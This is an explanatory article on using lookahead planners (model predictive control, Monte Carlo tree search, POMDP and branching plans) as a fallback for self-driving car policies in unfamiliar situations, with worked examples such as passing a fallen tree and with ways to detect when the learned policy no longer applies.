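# Lookahead planning as a fallback for self-driving cars in situations their learned policies do not cover

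## Why would a self-driving car need to look ahead when it has already learned to drive?

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Many times a second, it has to choose a movement based on data from cameras and other sensors. There are two broad ways to make that choice. A *learned policy* is a trained model that maps the current driving situation directly to an action or a short path. A *lookahead planner* simulates the results of several candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

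A car can use both a learned policy and a lookahead planner. In one design, the policy handles everyday driving and the planner is a *fallback*, a method that takes over when the main one is unfit for the situation. The case for this design depends on what the policy fails to learn and whether simulation can make up for it.

### One decision, two methods

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a narrow two-way street, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane.

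A policy is a function that takes the scene as input. In *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Volkswagen company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, the inputs are a navigation instruction, the car's own position and speed, and sensor data such as camera images. The output is a path of evenly spaced points and the timing of the car's progress along it. Conventional controllers convert the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. At the van, the policy might output a stop because drivers in the training data mostly stopped in similar scenes. It does not work out what would happen if the car pulled out instead.

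A planner starts with a set of possible actions, such as waiting behind the van, pulling out slowly, or pulling out briskly. For each action, a *forward model* predicts how the car and the other road users will move over a *horizon* of perhaps five seconds. In these simulations, the two cars meet alongside the van if the car pulls out slowly, and pass with little room to spare if it pulls out briskly. Waiting delays the car by a few seconds but carries almost no risk, so the planner chooses to wait.

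The learned policy and lookahead planning reach the same decision here, and the policy uses less computation. They will probably differ when the training data contain nothing like the scene in front of the car.

### How a policy drifts away from its training data

Engineers most commonly train driving policies by imitation, according to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026). The model learns to reproduce the paths in recordings of human driving. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. *OPTED* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more interaction. For a camera-based policy, every step of that interaction requires a compute-intensive simulation of what the sensors would show.

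Training a policy to imitate an expert driver reduces its errors in the states the expert visited, but on the road its small errors carry the car into states the expert never demonstrated. Dean Pomerleau's group ran into this problem in the late 1980s with an early self-driving car. *DART* (2017) recounts that the car would steer towards the edge of the road and be unable to recover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calculate how an imitator's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in states the expert visited. Over T steps, its chance of making a first mistake is about Tε. After that mistake it may be in an unfamiliar state and go wrong on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore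 reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others. This is a worst case, but some problems reach it. For continuous actions such as steering, the worst case is more severe. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. They also found ways to avoid this, including policies that output several actions at a time and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

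Current driving models show signs of the same problem. Zhong and colleagues ran SimLingo, a widely used camera-based policy, on a simulated benchmark and found that collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. SimLingo often came close to colliding when it drove, but its training data contained few examples of how to escape such situations. The standard remedy, which Ross and colleagues introduced as DAgger, is to let the policy drive, have an expert supply the right action in the states it reaches, and retrain on the enlarged data. Zhong and colleagues used a version in which they checked the expert's plans in simulation, a form of lookahead at training time. SimLingo's success rate on a separate test of unfamiliar scenarios rose from 55% to 63%.

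That still leaves more than a third of those scenarios unsolved. Retraining of this kind covers the states that a policy's own mistakes produce during practice, but a car can encounter others on the road. An *unfamiliar situation*, which researchers call "out of distribution", is unlike those in the training data, so the policy's good record gives little reason to trust its output there. A car can drift into such a situation or come upon one suddenly.

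### Russell's argument for lookahead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018 that cars would need lookahead to deal with the second kind of trouble.

The case for looking ahead starts from the premise that a car's safety depends on rare moments. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel, and could make a fatal mistake in any one of them. Following a white line across a country is easy compared with handling the odd cases.

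The next premise is that nobody can write a rule for every odd case. According to Russell, Google's early self-driving car used vision software to detect cars, pedestrians and lane markings, and then a rule-based system to look up what to do. Engineers kept meeting situations the rules did not cover, such as a little girl cycling the wrong way round a traffic circle. They added more rules, went out again and found another gap, and the process did not converge.

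A chess program, by contrast, constantly reaches positions that are new to it. It doesn't need a rule for each one, because it lists the possible moves, works out where they lead, rates the results and picks the best. Russell's last premise comes from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go. AlphaGo plays well without lookahead and far better with it. Russell expected the same of driving, where a system without lookahead could be pretty good but not good enough. He therefore ruled out both hand-written rules and "end-to-end" neural networks, which go straight from sensor data to driving.

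The evidence against rule-based systems is stronger than the evidence against learned policies. A rule-based system has no output when no rule matches, whereas a learned policy always outputs something, and the output may be sensible. The example of the girl on the bicycle shows that hand-written rules don't cover every situation, but not that a trained network would have failed at the same traffic circle. The argument against networks rests on the comparison with board games.

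In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, with and without its search. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The neural network alone scored 3,055, just below the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, the program scored 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the program with search. The network's strength without search also owed much to lookahead, because it was trained largely to predict the moves that the search preferred.

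The gain is sometimes smaller, and looking ahead takes time. One recent chess model improves by about 310 Elo points when it searches, according to *CHSM8* (2026), but its time per move rises from 24 to 759 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometers per hour travels more than ten meters in 759 milliseconds. A good enough policy can also beat a weaker one that looks ahead. In head-to-head games, two other models that did not search finished 50 to 70 points ahead of this one even when it searched.

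The two methods are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the policy network of the chess engine Leela with its search switched off. On difficult puzzles that the network solved, the researchers could predict the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92% accuracy, and disrupting the activity tied to that future move made the network worse at choosing its current move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect up to seven moves ahead, but found that it varied greatly with the position. A driving policy might also learn some lookahead, but this skill would come from the training data, so it would be risky to rely on in situations the data do not resemble.

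Russell named the main weakness of the comparison with chess in the same interview. A chess program's forward model is exact because the rules, the full board and the opponent's goal are all given. A car's forward model depends on guesses about people. A driver with a flashing turn signal may be about to turn, may have forgotten the signal, or may be drunk. Other drivers also react to what the car does, as when two vehicles compete for one gap at a freeway entrance.

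AlphaGo Zero searches before every move, and Russell's argument, if it holds, favors a car that always looks ahead rather than one that does so only as a fallback. A car with the fallback design must also detect when its learned policy does not cover a situation.

### The Berkeley automated taxi

Russell said in 2018 that researchers at Berkeley had been calling for lookahead in automated vehicles since the 1990s. The main project of that period was the Bayesian Automated Taxi, or BATmobile. In *The BATmobile* (1995), Forbes, Huang and colleagues described a simulated car built on dynamic probabilistic networks, models that update the probabilities of things the car cannot observe directly as new sensor readings arrive. They designed it to cope with noisy or failed sensors and with uncertainty about other drivers, and reported that it handled a variety of difficult situations.

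Inferring other drivers' intentions is the part of this work most relevant to lookahead. Wellman and Russell (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Reasoning for Traffic Monitoring and Vehicle Control*, give the example of a car behind one's own in the middle lane that moves into the right lane. Their model put the probability that it was overtaking at 0.35, because drivers prefer to pass on the left. The probability rose to 0.53 when the model also included the fact that another vehicle was blocking the left side. Similarly, a model could predict that a car approaching debris would swerve left or right rather than continue straight. A forward model needs such predictions to simulate anything useful.

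Wellman and Russell's report demonstrates traffic estimation much better than it demonstrates lookahead, because their simulated car chose its actions with what they call a "simple decision-tree based" system. Sensors also limited the project. Russell recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that with perfect perception the simulated car could drive safely for a long time, even among misbehaving drivers, but that the group could not make real detection and tracking reliable enough, particularly at night and in bad weather.

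### Three ways a situation can be unfamiliar

Whether lookahead can help depends on what the policy has not learned. These gaps can be provisionally divided into three cases, though this is not an established taxonomy.

The car may meet an object that never appeared in training, such as an animal or fallen cargo. A planner can steer around an object it cannot identify, as long as the sensors detect something solid and roughly how it is moving. If perception misses the object, every simulated future will also lack it. The Berkeley group had this kind of sensor problem, and more planning would not have solved it.

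The car may instead meet familiar objects in a new arrangement. Bicycles, children and traffic circles are all common, and only the girl's direction of travel was unusual. Here a planner has most of what it needs. It can project her path around the circle, project the car's path, and find where they cross. *Probabilistic MDP-behavior planning for cars* argues for this kind of planning in general. Its program derives decisions from knowledge of how road users behave over time, so it does not first have to recognize the situation as one of a fixed set.

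Finally, a familiar scene may involve an unfamiliar meaning or rule. For example, when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car may detect the officer, the light and the other vehicles correctly and predict all their movements, yet still reject the right action because its scoring counts driving through a red light as a violation. Simulating further ahead does not fix this, because the error is in the scoring.

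Chess offers a rough test of the last two cases. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a policy to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search, and then had it play without search against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Against the people and programs on the website Lichess, however, its rating hardly changed, at 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest this is because Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, while human players rely on memorized openings and so also play worse in Chess960.

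They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. Standard Stockfish could not play it because its objective is checkmate. The policy made legal moves about 96% of the time and won some games, but a version of Stockfish with the rules of Horde built in beat it at all five strengths. Search therefore worked well only when the engine had the right objective.

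These results suggest that lookahead should help a self-driving car most with new arrangements of familiar objects. Chess makes this hypothesis look stronger in one respect, because a chess program's forward model stays exact when the pieces are shuffled. A car's forward model may have learned from the same recordings as its policy. If all the cyclists in those recordings rode the right way round, the model may predict that the girl is about to turn back, and the planner will then choose confidently based on a future that does not happen. Policies can also generalize. On puzzles with piece combinations absent from its training, such as three white queens, Mészáros and colleagues' model found the full solution 54.7% of the time, against 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. Driving tests would count against the hypothesis if policies lost little on rearranged scenes and planners gained no more there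 than in everyday traffic.

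## How does a lookahead planner choose an action?

A lookahead planner works in a cycle. It estimates the current position, speed and heading of the car and of everything near it, then generates, simulates and scores candidate actions. The car carries out only the first part of the best one before the planner takes in new sensor data and starts again, so if an oncoming car is faster than predicted, the next plan can allow for it. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the carmaker Li Auto, gives 100 milliseconds as the conventional length of a cycle.

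### What the planner minimizes

Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, state the planning problem in a general form that most other planners also approximate:

minimize c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + … + c(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

subject to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), with x(k) in X and u(k) in U

Here x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is the control, such as braking or steering. The function c gives the cost of each step, and V gives the terminal cost of the state at the horizon N, where the plan ends. The function f is the part of the forward model that predicts how the car itself will move. The model also predicts how other road users will move, and X, the set of allowed states, excludes the places they are likely to occupy. The set U contains the controls that the brakes, engine and steering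 can deliver.

The cost function defines good driving. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2023), it is a weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort and progress. One version of the safety cost is zero while another vehicle is beyond a threshold distance, rises as 1/d when the distance d falls below the threshold, and becomes infinite in a collision. The comfort cost grows with the square of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The progress cost grows with the distance still to go. The weights determine how the planner trades these aims off against each other. For example, a planner with a very heavy penalty for crossing the center line might wait behind an obstacle indefinitely.

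### A fallen tree

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s on a two-way road, and a fallen tree blocks its lane 40 meters ahead. An oncoming car is 120 meters away, travelling at 12 m/s. To pass the tree, the car must move into the opposite lane, and it will be back in its own lane 60 meters from where it is now. For simplicity, both cars have zero length.

Passing the tree immediately at constant speed would take six seconds. The two cars are 120 meters apart and approach each other at 22 m/s, so they would collide after about 5.5 seconds, when the first car has covered about 55 meters and is still in the wrong lane. Braking avoids the collision. If the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car at 2.5 m/s², it travels 5 meters before it starts to slow and another 20 before it stops, 15 meters short of the tree.

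A planner with a four-second horizon might choose to pass anyway. At four seconds, the passing car is level with the tree and the oncoming car is still 32 meters away, so a plain collision check detects no collision. Passing also makes more progress, covering 40 meters in that time compared with about 25 for braking.

Replanning might still prevent the collision, but just barely. After about 1.5 seconds, the collision falls within the four-second horizon. The car is then 25.5 meters from the tree and needs 25 meters to stop. If it had been traveling at 11 m/s, braking at 2.5 m/s² would not have been enough.

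A longer horizon or a better test of where the plan ends solves this problem. The terminal cost can penalize a plan that leaves the car in the opposite lane with another vehicle 1.5 seconds away. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes a stricter rule that requires every plan to end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. A car waiting behind the tree would normally meet this condition, but a car beside the tree facing oncoming traffic would not.

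After stopping, the car can let the oncoming vehicle go by and then pass the tree from a standstill. It must travel 35 meters to get back into its own lane, which takes √(2 × 35/a) seconds at a constant acceleration a. Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, give their simulated timid, normal and aggressive drivers maximum accelerations of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0 m/s². At the normal driver's 1.4 m/s², the maneuver takes 7.1 seconds. Another oncoming car at 12 m/s would travel 85 meters in that time, so the waiting car needs 35 + 85 = 120 meters of clear road ahead.

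| Acceleration | Time to cover 35 m | Clear road needed if oncoming traffic does 12 m/s | Clear road needed if oncoming traffic does 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s² | 9.4 s | 147 m | 222 m |
| 1.4 m/s² | 7.1 s | 120 m | 176 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 5.9 s | 106 m | 153 m |

These distances include no margin. A two-second margin would add 24 meters at the lower speed. The car in Hoel and colleagues' simulation detected other vehicles only within 100 meters, which would be too short for any row of the table. The planner also needs a horizon of six to nine seconds to simulate the whole maneuver.

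### Simulating a short list of candidates

The simplest planners generate a few candidate actions and simulate each one. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) introduced one called PDM-Closed in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They tested it in nuPlan, a simulator that recreates scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

PDM-Closed first finds the center line of the lanes along its route. It forecasts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It then generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three sideways positions (on the center line, 1 meter to the left and 1 meter to the right). Within each proposal, a formula from traffic research called the Intelligent Driver Model sets the car's acceleration:

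acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²]

In this formula, v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead, g the gap the car should keep, a the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches its target speed. As it approaches another vehicle, the last term grows and the car begins to brake.

The planner simulates each proposal for four seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. It uses the same type of steering controller and vehicle model as nuPlan, so it scores the path the car would drive, which can differ from the proposed path. The scoring resembles nuPlan's, in which a collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero, and leaving the road or driving the wrong way incurs a heavy penalty. The rest of the score depends on progress, comfort, the speed limit and the time to a possible collision.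 The planner selects the proposal with the highest score. If it predicts that even this proposal will lead to a collision within two seconds, it overrides it with emergency braking.

A decision takes 91 milliseconds. The constant-speed forecasts are crude, but removing them cut the planner's driving score from 92 to 86 out of 100.

PDM-Closed can choose only from its 15 proposals, and none of them goes around a tree that blocks the whole lane, because the planner does not change lanes and shifts sideways by at most 1 meter. At best, the car would stop behind the tree and stay there. The emergency brake would be of little use to a planner that had already chosen to pass. Two seconds before the collision, the car would be about 5 meters from the tree and probably in the opposite lane, where stopping would leave it in the oncoming car's path. Such a planner does not need training data about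 fallen trees, but it can get past one only if its designers included a maneuver that does so.

### Optimizing a continuous path

*Model predictive control* treats the controls at each step as adjustable numbers instead of choosing from a fixed list. A numerical solver searches for the combination that satisfies the constraints at the lowest total cost.

In Bouzidi and colleagues' version, the state consists of the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. The controls are the jerk and the rate at which the steering angle changes. The car's forward model is a "kinematic bicycle", which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one. The heading changes at a rate of v × tan(δ)/l, where v is the speed, δ is the steering angle and l is the distance between the axles. For example, a car with 3 meters between its axles, traveling at 10 m/s with its wheels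 turned by 5 degrees, changes direction by about 17 degrees per second. The cost function penalizes harsh control and distance from a reference path, and rewards progress along it.

The solver can find a smooth swerve that leaves only the clearance the constraints require. However, obstacles divide the free space into separate regions. Stopping behind the tree and driving around it are both sensible, but a path halfway between them hits the tree. A solver that improves a path in small steps often cannot get from one region to another, so the planner needs a way to choose a region first.

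Bouzidi and colleagues compute the car's reachable set, which contains every state the car could get to within its acceleration limits without entering occupied space. They divide the set into corridors, each corresponding to a different maneuver, and normally select the corridor with the largest area. To save computation, they assume that the car changes lanes at most once within a horizon of up to five seconds. Passing a fallen tree takes two lane changes, one out and one back, so a planner with this assumption could not represent the whole maneuver. Like the 15 proposals of PDM-Closed, the assumption works in ordinary traffic but limits what the planner can do in an unusual situation.

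### Searching a tree of actions

A planner that looks several decisions ahead soon has too many possible sequences to simulate them all. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car chooses among 15 accelerations every quarter of a second. Over five seconds, that gives 15²⁰ possible sequences, or more than 10²³. *Monte Carlo tree search*, a version of which AlphaGo used to look ahead, simulates a small sample of the sequences and concentrates on the promising ones.

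Stegmaier, Kurzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Environments with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, break the method into four steps, which the program repeats until it runs out of time:

1. Starting from the current situation, follow the most promising actions already in the tree until reaching a situation with an untried action.
2. Add that action to the tree.
3. Simulate onward with a simple rule, such as choosing at random, until the end of the horizon.
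4. Update the average result and the visit count of every action along the way.

To decide which action is most promising in the first step, the search commonly uses this formula:

score(a) = Q(a) + C × √(ln N / n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total number of simulations that have passed through this point in the tree. The first term favors actions that have gone well so far, the second favors actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets the balance between them. An untried action has an infinite score, so the search tries every action at least once.

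A learned policy can make the search faster by suggesting where to look. In Hoel and colleagues' planner, a neural network estimates how good a situation is and gives each action a probability P(a), known as a *prior*. Their selection formula is:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(N + 1) / (n(a) + 1)

In a test of the planner, a simulated truck had to cross a busy four-lane highway to reach an exit. The network alone succeeded in 14% of trials, search alone in 70%, and the two combined in all of them. With the network's prior, ten search iterations matched what search alone achieved with 2,000. In one trial, the truck could reach the exit only by slowing down first and then making several lane changes, and search alone never found that sequence.

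### How a wrong prior can hide the right action

In Hoel and colleagues' formula, the prior multiplies the whole exploration term, so the search may never try an action to which the network assigns a very low probability.

Suppose a network has learned from roads where cars always kept to their own lane. At the fallen tree, it assigns a prior probability of 0.001 to passing in the opposite lane, even though that lane is now clear and passing is the best choice. Suppose also that the average result of waiting is 0.05 higher than the starting estimate for passing, on a scale where the best possible result is 1. Hoel and colleagues used c = 0.1 and 2,000 iterations. With those settings, the exploration bonus for passing reaches only 0.1 × 0.001 × √2,001, or about 0.0045, which is too small to make up the 0.05 difference. The search never simulates passing and would need about 250,000 iterations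 to try it once. If the network had given equal priors to five actions, the search would have tried passing within about a dozen iterations.

This is a particular problem for a fallback, because the planner takes over when there is reason to doubt the learned policy. If the prior comes from that same policy, the search overlooks the same actions the policy does. The forward model might correctly predict that passing is safe, but the planner never runs the model on that action.

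Two changes would reduce the risk. During training, Hoel and colleagues replaced a quarter of the prior with random noise so that the search would explore more, but they did not do this when testing the planner. If a planner replaced a quarter of the prior with equal probabilities for all actions while driving, the prior of 0.001 would rise to about 0.05, and the search would try passing after roughly 125 iterations. Peridis and colleagues use a formula that adds the prior as a separate term and leaves the ordinary exploration term unchanged, so a low prior can delay an action but cannot exclude it for long.

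In *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how out-of-date guidance affects search. One test used Frozen Lake, a simple game in which a character crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. They trained neural networks on ice where every step went in the intended direction, then made the ice so slippery that only a third of steps did. Plain search with an updated forward model scored 0.866 out of 1, while an AlphaZero-style search with its old network scored 0.114.

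Old guidance was sometimes still useful. When the researchers raised gravity about fivefold in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the guided search scored 1,920 and plain search scored 779. AlphaZero's network also estimates how good each situation is, so the experiments do not separate the effect of a bad prior from that of bad estimates. These are toy problems, but they show that a network trained for one set of conditions can make a search much worse in another, even when the search's forward model is up to date.

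### Planning when intentions are hidden

No sensor can measure whether the oncoming driver has noticed the tree and intends to slow down. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, mathematically describes a series of decisions in which part of the state is hidden. In *HyPlan* (2025), for example, the car can observe where other road users are but not where they are going. A POMDP planner keeps a *belief*, which gives a probability to each possible hidden state, and updates it after every observation.

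Suppose the planner starts with a 30% probability that the oncoming driver will give way. One second later, the oncoming car has slowed from 12 to 10 m/s. If 80% of drivers who are giving way slow down like this, and 10% of other drivers do, Bayes' rule raises the probability to (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 77%. If the oncoming car had not slowed, the probability would have fallen to about 9%.

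An exact solution would have to consider every belief that future observations might produce. Stegmaier and colleagues note that this is intractable for all but the smallest problems, so practical planners simplify the calculation.

One simplification is to plan only for the most likely hidden state. Hoel and colleagues' planner keeps 500 guesses about other drivers' characteristics, such as their desired speed and following distance, and weights each guess by how well it predicts what those drivers do. The search then uses only the guess with the highest weight. With two possible intentions, a planner of this type would treat the oncoming driver as certain to give way once the probability of giving way passed 50%, which would be reckless when being wrong means a head-on collision.

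Stegmaier and colleagues keep more of the belief, although theirs is about sensor errors rather than intentions. They run searches from many possible starting states and compare how each action turns out across them. One way they choose the final action is by *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. This ranks an action low if it sometimes ends in a crash, even if it usually goes well.

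Jin and colleagues sample 64 scenarios from the belief, with one predicted path for each road user in each scenario. Their planner has nine actions, made up of three routes with three sideways positions each. An action lasts two seconds and the horizon is eight seconds. The planner estimates the value of an action a as follows:

value(a) ≈ average over all scenarios of [immediate reward + γ × value of the best continuation in that scenario]

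The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Planning takes 9 to 14 milliseconds, or about 65 milliseconds including the time to predict other road users' paths.

A random sample can miss rare behavior. An intention with a probability of 1% has a 53% chance of appearing in none of 64 scenarios. When the planner refines its chosen route, it therefore draws a new sample with more of the dangerous intentions and adjusts the weights so that the average remains correct.

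The value formula, an approximation known as QMDP, treats everyone's intentions as known after the car's first action. This can make delay look safer than it is. At the fallen tree, holding speed for two seconds looks attractive because the formula treats the oncoming driver's intention as known by then, which would settle whether to pass or brake. But the car is then only 20 meters from the tree. If the driver's intention is still unclear, the car has to brake at more than 3.3 m/s² to stop in time, allowing for the half-second delay.

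QMDP also assigns no value to finding out what the driver intends. A car might edge toward the center line to see whether the oncoming driver reacts. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) builds this tactic, called active probing, into its planner. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully plan for such information gathering, although it does use new observations as they arrive.

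### Plans that branch

A planner can also prepare for several intentions at once. The most cautious way is to find a single plan that is safe whatever the oncoming driver does, but Bouzidi and colleagues point out that such plans are often too conservative, because they ignore what the car will learn along the way. Their alternative is a *branching plan*, or contingency plan, which has a separate branch for each predicted future but the same controls in every branch at the start:

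minimize the sum over all branches s of π(s) × cost(s)

subject to u(k, s) = u(k, s′) for every pair of branches s and s′, up to the branching time

Here π(s) is usually the probability of the future that branch s prepares for. The branches must begin with the same controls because the car can do only one thing at a time and does not yet know which future will occur.

At the fallen tree, the self-driving car might hold 10 m/s for one second in both branches. If the oncoming car has been braking at 2 m/s² from the start, it will stop 84 meters from the self-driving car's starting point. The self-driving car can then continue past the tree and return to its lane at the 60-meter mark, 24 meters before the point where the oncoming car will stop. If the oncoming car has not slowed, the self-driving car brakes and stops 5 meters short of the tree. Braking immediately would have left 15 meters,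 so waiting uses 10 meters of room but gives the car a chance to pass without stopping.

The car has to commit before it has learned much if the plan branches too early, and it loses some options if the plan branches too late. In this example the limit is 1.5 seconds, after which braking at 2.5 m/s² can no longer stop the car before it reaches the tree. Bouzidi and colleagues use reachable sets to calculate the latest time at which all the branches are still feasible.

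The number of branches can grow quickly. Four road users with two possible intentions each produce 16 combinations, and more if the plan branches repeatedly. Bouzidi and colleagues reduce the number by merging similar corridors and keeping only the space they share, so that the merged branch is safe in each predicted future.

The branches also depend on how the forward model predicts other drivers' behavior. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one model in which the other driver carries on much as before, with some random variation, and a second in which the driver responds to what the car does. With the second model, the planner can find that pulling out slightly would cause an oncoming driver to slow down, but it can also choose actions that are too risky if the real driver is not paying attention.

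A branching plan works only if the car can tell the futures apart in time. Zheng and colleagues include this condition in their general formula by requiring two branches to share the same actions until the available information distinguishes them. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), which is not about driving, applies a similar rule. It sorts simulated futures into two groups by how they would look to the agent and requires the same plan for every future in a group.

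Other planners simplify this step. In an example from *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025), the planner assumes that once the plan branches, the car will know for certain whether another vehicle will yield. At the fallen tree, the planner would be only 77% sure after one second that the oncoming car was yielding, even if that car had slowed to 10 m/s. Following the passing branch could then carry a 23% risk of a head-on collision, so the car should brake.

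## How can a car tell that its learned policy no longer applies?

A fallback needs a *trigger*, a test for when to switch from the learned policy to the lookahead planner. The policy does not provide one by itself, because it outputs a path even for images unlike any in its training data, and a bad path has the same format as a good one.

Some models also output probabilities, but these can be misleading. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs and has no output for "neither". Such a network typically computes a score for each animal and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the scores are 6 for cat and 1 for dog, the probability of "cat" is e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3%. A photograph of an airplane can produce scores like these if it happens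 to contain features that distinguish cats from dogs.

Researchers have therefore developed separate triggers. A trigger's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of unfamiliar situations in which it raises an alarm, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of familiar situations in which it does so. Lowering the alarm threshold increases both. A common measure of performance across thresholds is the AUROC, the probability that the trigger scores a random unfamiliar situation higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect trigger gives 1. Delay also matters, because an alarm is of little use once the car no longer has room to brake.

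Many studies test whether a trigger predicts the policy's failures, which matters more for a fallback than whether it detects unfamiliar scenes. The two differ because a policy can cope with some unfamiliar scenes and fail in familiar ones.

### Disagreement among several models

Models that learn the same task from the same data tend to agree in situations the data cover well and to differ elsewhere. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, turned this into a trigger. They trained several models on random samples of the same expert driving. Each model rates a proposed path by how likely an expert would be to drive it, and the trigger is the variance of the ratings:

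u(y) = variance over all models k of log q(y | x, θₖ)

Here y is the path, x is the scene, and q(y | x, θₖ) is the likelihood that the model with parameters θₖ assigns to the path. On a familiar street, three models might give log-likelihoods of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, a variance of about 0.007. On a roundabout, which their training data did not include, the log-likelihoods might be −2, −4 and −9, a variance of about 8.7.

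To test the idea, the researchers created simulated scenes called CARNOVEL. The models learned from driving in one virtual town, then faced roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles that their training had not included. For each driving method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement among the models was a useful warning sign, but a single model's likelihood was not.

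Filos and colleagues also used the models' ratings to choose a path, picking the one whose lowest rating was highest. Compared with using a single model, this cautious rule raised the success rate from 70% to 87.5% on hills and from 20% to 42% on roundabouts. The car still failed on most roundabouts, even though the method could detect that something was wrong.

The models in an ensemble learn from the same data, so they can all agree on a wrong path. Li and colleagues list ensembles among the remedies that do not fix the underlying problem. *Mimir* (2025) notes that ensembles also take a lot of computation, because developers have to train several models. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies.

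*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses dropout to estimate uncertainty in 113,000 simulated driving episodes. The car crashed, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01% of the least uncertain tenth of episodes and 14.96% of the most uncertain tenth. Uncertainty is therefore a good guide to difficulty, but switching to a fallback in the most uncertain tenth would be unnecessary about 85% of the time. The benefit of reacting to uncertainty can also be small. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simple rule that accounts for uncertainty raises the driving score by 1.7%.

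### Distance from the training data

A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces an output. If a scene's features are far from those of the training scenes, the scene may be unfamiliar. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z contains the features of the new scene, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary together. A feature's deviation from its average counts for less if that feature varied a lot in training.

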